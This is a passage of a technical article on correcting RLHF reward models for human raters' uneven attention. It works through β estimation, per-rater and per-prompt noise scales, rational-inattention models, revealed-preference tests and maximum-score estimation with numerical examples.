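Some methods for choosing pairs could make things worse. A developer who trusts the Bradley-Terry model will favour pairs that split raters evenly, but if raters split evenly because they aren't looking closely, extra labels on those pairs are little better than coin flips. A more sensible plan is to collect quick labels on every pair and then pay for careful study of some that split evenly, starting with those where a mistake could be dangerous. The quick and careful labels will have different βs, so the developer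 should record which is which before fitting a reward model to both.

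## Fitting a reward model that allows attention to vary

A developer who already has the labels can try to correct for uneven attention while fitting the reward model. The options range from estimating one β for the whole dataset to solving each rater's attention problem inside the likelihood. Methods that allow more to vary require more information beyond the choices, because the choices alone would be consistent with almost any reward.

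### One β estimated from data

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* compared a fitted β with the usual default of 1. In its simulations, people moved through small grid worlds where the reward depended on the colours of the squares. The paper estimated β from 20 pieces of feedback on four reward functions that the experimenters supplied, then used it to interpret five more pieces on an unknown one. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β gave much better results than the default and nearly matched the true β.

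Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. To see why, suppose a learner starts out undecided between two candidate rewards, one in which A is better by 1 and one in which B is better by 1. Each vote for A multiplies the odds of the first candidate by exp(β̂), where β̂ is the value of β the learner assumes. A rater with a true β of 0.5 gives the worse option a majority in about 28% of sets of five votes. If that majority is three to two, a learner with β̂ = 0.5 assigns the wrong reward a probability of 62%, and one with β̂ = 4 assigns it 98%. A low β̂ is less risky because, when people never make mistakes, the true reward fits their choices at least as well as any other, whatever the value of β̂.

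This advice suits a learner whose candidate rewards have a fixed scale. An RLHF reward model can fit reward gaps of any size, and dividing the log odds by a β̂ that is too low makes every gap too large. This weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward, so in RLHF it is safer to set β̂ too high than too low.

The paper also claims that a fitted β can compensate for many systematic biases. Fitting β helped when simulated people were short-sighted or attended mainly to the most intense moments of an experience, but not when they were optimistic about what would happen next. The researchers attributed this difference partly to how well β transferred between reward functions. The fitted β was almost the same under every reward function for short-sighted people, but it varied for optimistic people. Even for the biases where fitting helped, a learner given the exact bias often did much better.

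In a user study, seven people then each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The experimenters made the controls slippery to make demonstrating hard. Fitting β improved learning from the demonstrations but mattered little for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β was especially helpful when the learner could choose which kind of question to ask. In the simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons at high values of β and less informative at low values, even when β was the same for both.

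Errors that vary with the stakes are harder to correct by calibration. Suppose the rater's β is 0.5 for greetings and 2 for drug questions, and the developer calibrates on equal numbers of each, all with a known gap of 1. She picks the better option 75% of the time overall, so the fitted β is about 1.11. Dividing her log odds by 1.11 gives gaps of 0.45 for greetings and 1.81 for drug questions. The average scale is about right, but the inferred gap for drug questions is still four times the gap for greetings, even though the true gaps are equal. If the developer had calibrated only on greetings, the inferred gap for drug questions would have been 4.

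Uneven attention therefore resembles optimism more than short-sightedness, because the right β differs from one set of choices to another. When β is calibrated with a made-up reward, people trying to score points in a game may also be more or less attentive than people who care about the outcome, so the fitted β reflects the stakes of the game.

### A β for each rater and subject

If the developer knows the coefficient βᵢ for each comparison, they can train the reward model to minimize the sum of −log σ(βᵢgᵢ), where gᵢ is the estimated gap. Each estimate then settles where βᵢgᵢ equals the observed log odds, so the greetings and drug questions both get their true gap of 1. Multiplying the ordinary loss by βᵢ instead would give the greetings less weight relative to other data, but a greeting pair with log odds of 0.5 would still get a gap of 0.5 if nothing else constrained it.

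The difficulty is finding βᵢ. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives each human teacher a separate β for each category of question, but focuses on the case where the developer already knows these β values.

Overlapping labels can supply some of this information. When two raters judge the same pairs, the gaps are the same for both, so the ratio of their log odds is the ratio of their βs. Suppose a pharmacist's log odds are 3 and a layperson's are 1 on the same drug pairs, while both have log odds of 0.5 on the same greetings. The pharmacist's β is then three times the layperson's for drugs and equal to it for greetings. This doesn't show how either person's β for drugs compares with their β for greetings, because no pair belongs to both subjects. To put the two subjects on a common scale, the developer could assume that the pharmacist has the same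 β for both. Comparing raters also requires that they want the same things, since a careful rater with unusual tastes would appear to have a low β.

*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) lets β be any function of the teacher and the two options. Daniels-Koch and Freedman simulated four teachers, each reliable in a different region of the task, and trained controllers for a pole on a cart and a walking figure. When the algorithm picked teachers at random, the walker earned an average final reward of 259. When it always asked the teacher with the highest β for each comparison, the walker earned 890. The cart improved from 396 to 756, but this gain is less certain because results varied so much between the five runs.

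Those gains came from sending questions to the right person and depended on knowing each teacher's true β, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge isn't possible with real people. A developer can still send drug questions to pharmacists without estimating β. Their simulation also contained comparisons that no teacher could judge well, because the two options came from different regions. Comparing only similar options avoided this problem but lowered the cart's reward to 580, possibly because the answers were uninformative.

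### Asking a language model which labels to trust

A developer without overlapping raters might ask a language model to spot unreliable labels. Horter and colleagues prompt a model to estimate the probability D that a person's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then set

β = σ(k(θ − D))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k controls how steeply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05.

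They tested this on questions designed to provoke biases such as the gambler's fallacy. For each question in the main experiment, they simulated three labels favouring the biased answer and one favouring the correct answer. After training with any fixed β on the larger of two datasets, the language model answered correctly about 2% of the time. With the adjusted β, it answered correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training.

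A short calculation explains both results. Let g be the learned gap in favour of the correct answer, and suppose correct labels get β₁ and biased labels get β₂. At g = 0, the slope of the loss is (3β₂ − β₁)/2. The fitted gap is positive only if this slope is negative, which requires β₁ > 3β₂. A fixed β makes the two equal and so cannot meet this condition, but a judge that clearly distinguishes the two kinds of label can.

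The calculation also shows how much the method relies on the judge. Horter and colleagues ran a version with equal numbers of biased and correct labels, so the labels carried no information about which answer was right. The trained model was right 82.7% of the time, close to the judge's 82.2% accuracy on validation pairs. Performance rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of the 21 types of bias on which the judge was over 85% accurate, and by at most 1 point for the four types on which the judge was barely better than chance.

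Because β here depends on which answer the person chose, the method can cancel a default, which a β for each prompt can't do. A judge that detected when raters had picked an answer for its confident tone could reduce the weight of those labels and leave the others alone. But then the formula no longer describes a person's choice, since the probabilities of choosing A and B needn't add up to 1. It is closer to a vote between the raters and the judge. If the judge also tends to treat confident answers as correct, it will fail to reduce the weight of the labels that most need correcting. Horter and colleagues recognize that overriding people's choices risks paternalism, and limit their method to errors that psychologists have documented. They didn't test it on labels from human raters.

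### A noise scale for each prompt

If each prompt has its own noise scale q = 1/β, binary choices identify only the reward gap between the two responses divided by q. To learn more than this ratio, Khorasani and colleagues use datasets in which annotators also say how strongly they prefer one response.

In one version of Khorasani and colleagues' model, the log odds that response A seems better than B by more than a margin m are (Δ − m)/q, where Δ is the reward gap between A and B and q is a scale. If the margins are known amounts of reward, a loop of comparisons can identify q. Suppose the margin is 1 for A over B, B over C, and A over C. Adding the first two log odds and subtracting the third cancels the reward gaps and leaves −1/q. With margins of 1, 1 and 2, the margins cancel too, and any q would fit. Khorasani and colleagues prove that, in general, q is identifiable exactly when the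 margins can't all be written as differences between fixed numbers attached to the responses.

In practice, they can't estimate q prompt by prompt, because "slightly better" doesn't correspond to a known amount of reward and most of their prompts have only one pair of responses. Instead, they train five preliminary models, use each to score the prompts it didn't train on, and fit a small network that predicts q from the prompt. They restrict q to between 0.5 and 2, which is just wide enough for the rater whose β is 2 for drug questions and 0.5 for greetings.

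The method seems to improve chatbots. Khorasani and colleagues used it to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and a separate reward model scored its responses above those from ordinary DPO on 65.3% of 800 prompts. When they set q to 1 everywhere and kept the rest of the method, the figure was 56.6%.

These results don't show that q measures attention, and Khorasani and colleagues don't claim that it does. The fitted scale may reflect an unclear prompt, a difficult task or an error in the preliminary models. They also prove that the basic method can give different scales to two prompts that differ only in how much their responses vary in length. Their best-performing version removes this effect by dividing each response's score by its length. A developer who wants better responses can judge the method by its win rate, but testing whether drug questions matter more than greetings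 would still require pairs with a known gap.

### Solving for attention inside the likelihood

A structural model replaces the adjustable β with an account of why the rater attends. The developer guesses the reward function, the rater's prior and λ, works out how the rater would choose, and compares those choices with the labels. A numerical search then improves the guess. For each guess, the program must find P0, how often the rater picks each option overall.

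As before, the standard way to find P0 is to guess it, average the choice probabilities that follow from the guess, and repeat with that average until it stops changing. This is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972 for problems in communication. With λ = 1 and a starting guess of P0 = 0.5, the rater who thinks a long answer has a 60% chance of being better by 1 and a 40% chance of being worse by 1 would pick it 73.1% of the time when it is better and 26.9% when it is worse. The average is 0.6 × 73.1% + 0.4 × 26.9% = 54.6%, which is the P0 for the next round.

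| Round | P0 at the start | Picks long answer when better | Picks long answer when worse | New P0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 26.9% | 54.6% |
| 2 | 54.6% | 76.6% | 30.7% | 58.2% |
| 3 | 58.2% | 79.1% | 33.9% | 61.0% |
| Limit | 71.6% | 87.3% | 48.2% | 71.6% |

After ten rounds P0 is 69%, and after twenty it is 71%. Progress is much slower near the point where she stops looking. At stakes of 0.4, where the correct P0 is 100%, each late round removes only about 0.1% of the remaining error. *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models* (Kristensen and Zhu, 2026) shows that the function P0 maximizes is concave under weak conditions, so a program can also search for its peak directly. For two options, the paper gives the exact range of known payoffs over which she still looks. The car buyer in the earlier example would check for the discount only at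 list prices between about 2.34 and 3.66.

Outside such a range, the model predicts the same choice every time, so a single click on the other option gives the whole dataset a likelihood of zero. The developer can avoid this by allowing a small rate of random clicks, or by letting people differ in unobserved ways, as Kristensen and Zhu do.

Knowing P0 gives the default, which is 0.93 here. A long answer that is worse by 1 has log odds of −0.07, and subtracting 0.93 recovers the true gap of −1.

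This correction is very sensitive to the assumed prior. If the rater actually gave the long answer a 70% chance of being better, her default would be 2.63, and subtracting 0.93 would remove only about a third of it. A developer could assume that her beliefs match the true frequencies in the dataset, but new raters may not know those frequencies.

### Priors that give a formula

Some priors make the inner calculation unnecessary. If the options look alike beforehand, the structural model reduces to the plain Boltzmann fit. A less restrictive prior uses a distribution that Scott Cardell described in 1997. Wang (2026) notes in *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* that Brown and Jeon used it to get closed-form choice probabilities in their insurance study.

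The derivation takes a few steps. Suppose option i's payoff is a known part aᵢ plus an uncertain part with standard deviation s. The rational inattention formula gives the same probabilities as a person who adds Gumbel noise of scale λ to vᵢ + λ log P0(i) and picks the largest total. If the uncertain part has the right Cardell distribution, adding it to this noise gives Gumbel noise again, with a larger scale κ. Averaging over the prior then gives

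P0(i) ∝ P0(i)^(λ/κ) exp(aᵢ/κ)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Collecting the powers of P0(i) gives P0(i) ∝ exp(aᵢ/(κ − λ)), so for two options

ℓ = (a_A − a_B)/(κ − λ) + Δ/λ, with κ = √(λ² + 6s²/π²)

The first term is the default. If λ = 1 and A starts ahead by 0.2, the default is 0.13 when s is 3, 0.75 when s is 1, and 2.73 when s is 0.5. Unlike in the two-outcome example, the rater never completely stops looking, because the Cardell distribution always leaves some chance of a large payoff.

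The formula makes fitting much easier, but it still requires a known part and an uncertain part in the same units. Premiums and drug costs meet this requirement because both are in dollars, but confidence and accuracy have no common unit, so a heavy weight on confidence could be fitted as either a default or a taste.

The developer can also leave the prior unspecified and estimate η as a free constant for each group of comparisons that raters approach with the same expectations. This is consistent with the theory, since almost any constant would be justified by some prior. The developer then can't predict how the default would change if the stakes did, but avoids the errors a wrong prior would cause.

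None of these versions corrects for uneven β unless λ can also vary. With a constant λ, the structural model assumes that accuracy rises with the stakes as fast as the Shannon model predicts, but accuracy rose far more slowly among the students who counted balls. The structural model can then correct the default and still leave the scale of the rewards as distorted as before.

### Identifying the cost of attention

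Economists have begun to work out what data would allow λ and the payoffs to vary with fewer assumptions. When the payoffs are known, the change in a rater's log odds from one payoff to another gives λ, just as it gave β for the known pairs. Kristensen and Zhu show that this works even if her beliefs are wrong, because her prior shifts both log odds equally.

When the payoffs aren't known, Kristensen and Zhu's method requires observed variables that separately move the known part of the payoff, the uncertain part and the cost of information. These variables must be independent of everything the researcher can't observe. The researcher can then partly recover the systematic parts of payoffs and costs, even if the prior is unknown. The researcher can also recover the prior if no unobserved differences between people remain, but otherwise has to assume that people's beliefs are close to the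 truth.

Wang studies people who are uncertain about their own tastes. The method requires two observed variables, one that changes the payoff and one that changes only the cost of information. Wang applies it to Mechanical Turk job postings that varied in the wage offered and in how much detail they gave about the work. Estimated information costs were lowest, close to zero, when the description included both the task and the amount of work.

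| Information cost | Average chance of taking a task | Wage elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 2.6% | 0.287 |
| Halved | 8.9% | 0.068 |
| Zero | 12.9% | 0.037 |

The elasticity measures how strongly the chance of taking a task responds to pay. Only the first row describes the workers' situation at the time; the other two are predictions from the fitted model. If those predictions are right, a Boltzmann learner would conclude that workers cared a lot about pay and disliked most tasks, when they mainly couldn't tell what the tasks involved. Wages are like the insurance premiums and list prices that people also overweighted, in that workers see them before making any effort.

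An RLHF developer could create a cost variable by highlighting, in a random half of comparisons, the sentences that differ between the two responses. This would make differences easier to find without changing what the responses are worth to the user. Finding a suitable payoff variable is harder, since raters would have to know its value before reading, and the developer would have to know that it didn't also affect what raters expected of the rest of the response.

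### Inequalities instead of estimates

All of these models assume a particular cost of information. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) instead uses Caplin and Dean's test to recover every reward and information cost that could explain a person's behavior. The person must face at least two environments with different rewards but the same prior and cost of information. The analyst must also know the true state each time, such as which answer was correct.

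The test consists of two sets of inequalities. The first requires that each action the person took had at least as high an average reward as any alternative, given what she had learned. The second requires that she could not have done better in either environment by attending as she did in the other. A standard linear program can check whether any rewards and attention costs satisfy all the inequalities.

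Suppose a rater is right 62% of the time about greetings and 88% of the time about drug answers, and let V be the value to her of a right answer in each subject. If careful reading costs her c more than skimming, using it on greetings would have gained her 0.26V for greetings at an extra cost of c. She didn't, so c is at least 0.26V for greetings. Skimming the drug answers would have saved c and lost 0.26V for drugs, so c is at most 0.26V for drugs. Together these imply that a right answer about drugs is worth at least as much to her as a right answer about greetings. It could be worth the same or a thousand times more. (The analyst must also exclude the trivial solution in which every reward is zero.)

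The set of rewards reflects how little the data contain, but a developer has to choose one reward from it to train a policy. Assuming a common information cost also rules out the possibility that drug answers are harder to check. Krishnamurthy was motivated partly by work with a social networking company that wanted to predict user sentiment about YouTube videos. No experimenter sets the true state in such data, so before running the test the analyst has to decide what viewers were uncertain about.

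### Trusting only the majority

If people choose the better option more than half the time in every pair, a developer can ignore β. The economist Charles Manski proposed an estimator based on this idea, called maximum score, in 1975. It finds the reward function that ranks the chosen option higher in as many individual choices as possible, and it doesn't matter whether the majority is 51% or 99%.

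Bradley-Terry put B first in Xing's three-item example, where raters chose A over B and A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. With 100 votes on each pair, the order A, B, C agrees with 60 + 60 + 88 = 208 votes, while B, A, C agrees with 188, so maximum score finds the right order. With the sparse comparisons that made Bradley-Terry rank B above A by adding up small gaps, maximum score could rank A and B in either order, because the majorities don't determine which ranks higher.

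Maximum score can also recover trade-offs. Suppose accuracy and warmth are in fact equally valuable, and raters compare an answer that is more accurate by 1 with one that is warmer by x. If most choose the accurate answer at x = 0.8 and the warm one at x = 1.25, a unit of warmth must be worth between 0.8 and 1.25 units of accuracy. This holds even if raters studied one pair far more closely than the other. Without pairs in which one answer is more accurate and the other is warmer, any positive weights would fit equally well.

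The method's error shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving the error takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times for logistic regression. Its objective also jumps whenever a predicted choice changes, so gradient descent can't train a neural network on it directly. Above all, it gives no scale for the reward gaps between individual responses, and RLHF needs that scale to determine how far to move the policy.

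Maximum score assumes only that raters choose the better option more often than the worse one, but unequal priors can break even this weak assumption. The worse option wins a majority whenever its default exceeds β times its disadvantage. The rater who expected long answers to be better picked them 86% of the time at stakes of 0.5, even when they were worse. Maximum score would count each of those majorities as evidence for the long answer.

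Adding a constant to the rule could absorb a fixed handicap, but the handicap here is η/β, which varies with the stakes. With λ = 1, it is 0.93 at stakes of 1 and 2.29 at stakes of 0.5. A separate constant for each level of stakes would allow for this change, but the developer still couldn't tell an expectation about long answers from a preference for them. The effect of screen position is easier to correct, because the developer can show each pair in both orders and count a majority only if the same response wins both times.

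### Choosing a correction

The choice depends mainly on what the developer knows besides the labels.

| What the developer has | Correction | Assumption most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with known gaps in every subject, balanced for defaults | A separate β and default for each subject | Known pairs are as hard to judge as the others |
| Several raters on the same pairs | A β for each rater | Raters want the same things |
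| Payoffs in a common unit, partly known in advance | A structural model | The prior and the cost of information are right |
| Many votes per pair, and a need only for order or trade-offs | Maximum score | Defaults never outweigh the true difference |
| One label per pair and nothing else | Plain Boltzmann, with a constant for position | β is the same everywhere |

The first row is the best starting point for most RLHF datasets. The developer estimates β and η for each subject from the known pairs, fixes them, and trains the reward model with the loss −log σ(βg + η) when the default favours the chosen response and −log σ(βg − η) when it favours the other one. A structural model makes more sense for choices about insurance, travel or shopping, where money is the common unit.

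Even with known pairs, the correction can do more harm than good if there are too few of them. Suppose β is really 1 in both subjects and the developer estimates each from 40 labels on pairs with a gap of 1. The ratio of the two estimates will typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.7, so dividing by them introduces a distortion where none existed. With 400 labels per subject, the typical factor is about 1.2. As a rough rule, the plain fit is safer when the true βs probably differ by less than this error.

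The plain fit is also safer than a correction based on a guess. Suppose β for drug questions is a quarter of its value for greetings, because drug answers are hard to check, but the developer assumes that raters study them more closely and sets β four times as high. The correction would then increase the distortion from fourfold to sixteenfold.

A developer with no known pairs can still check whether the problem matters by fitting the reward model three times, with β for serious prompts set to a quarter of its value for trivial ones, equal to it, and four times as high. If all three models score the same responses highest, the plain fit is adequate. If their rankings differ on some prompts, the developer should first collect known pairs on the subjects of those prompts.
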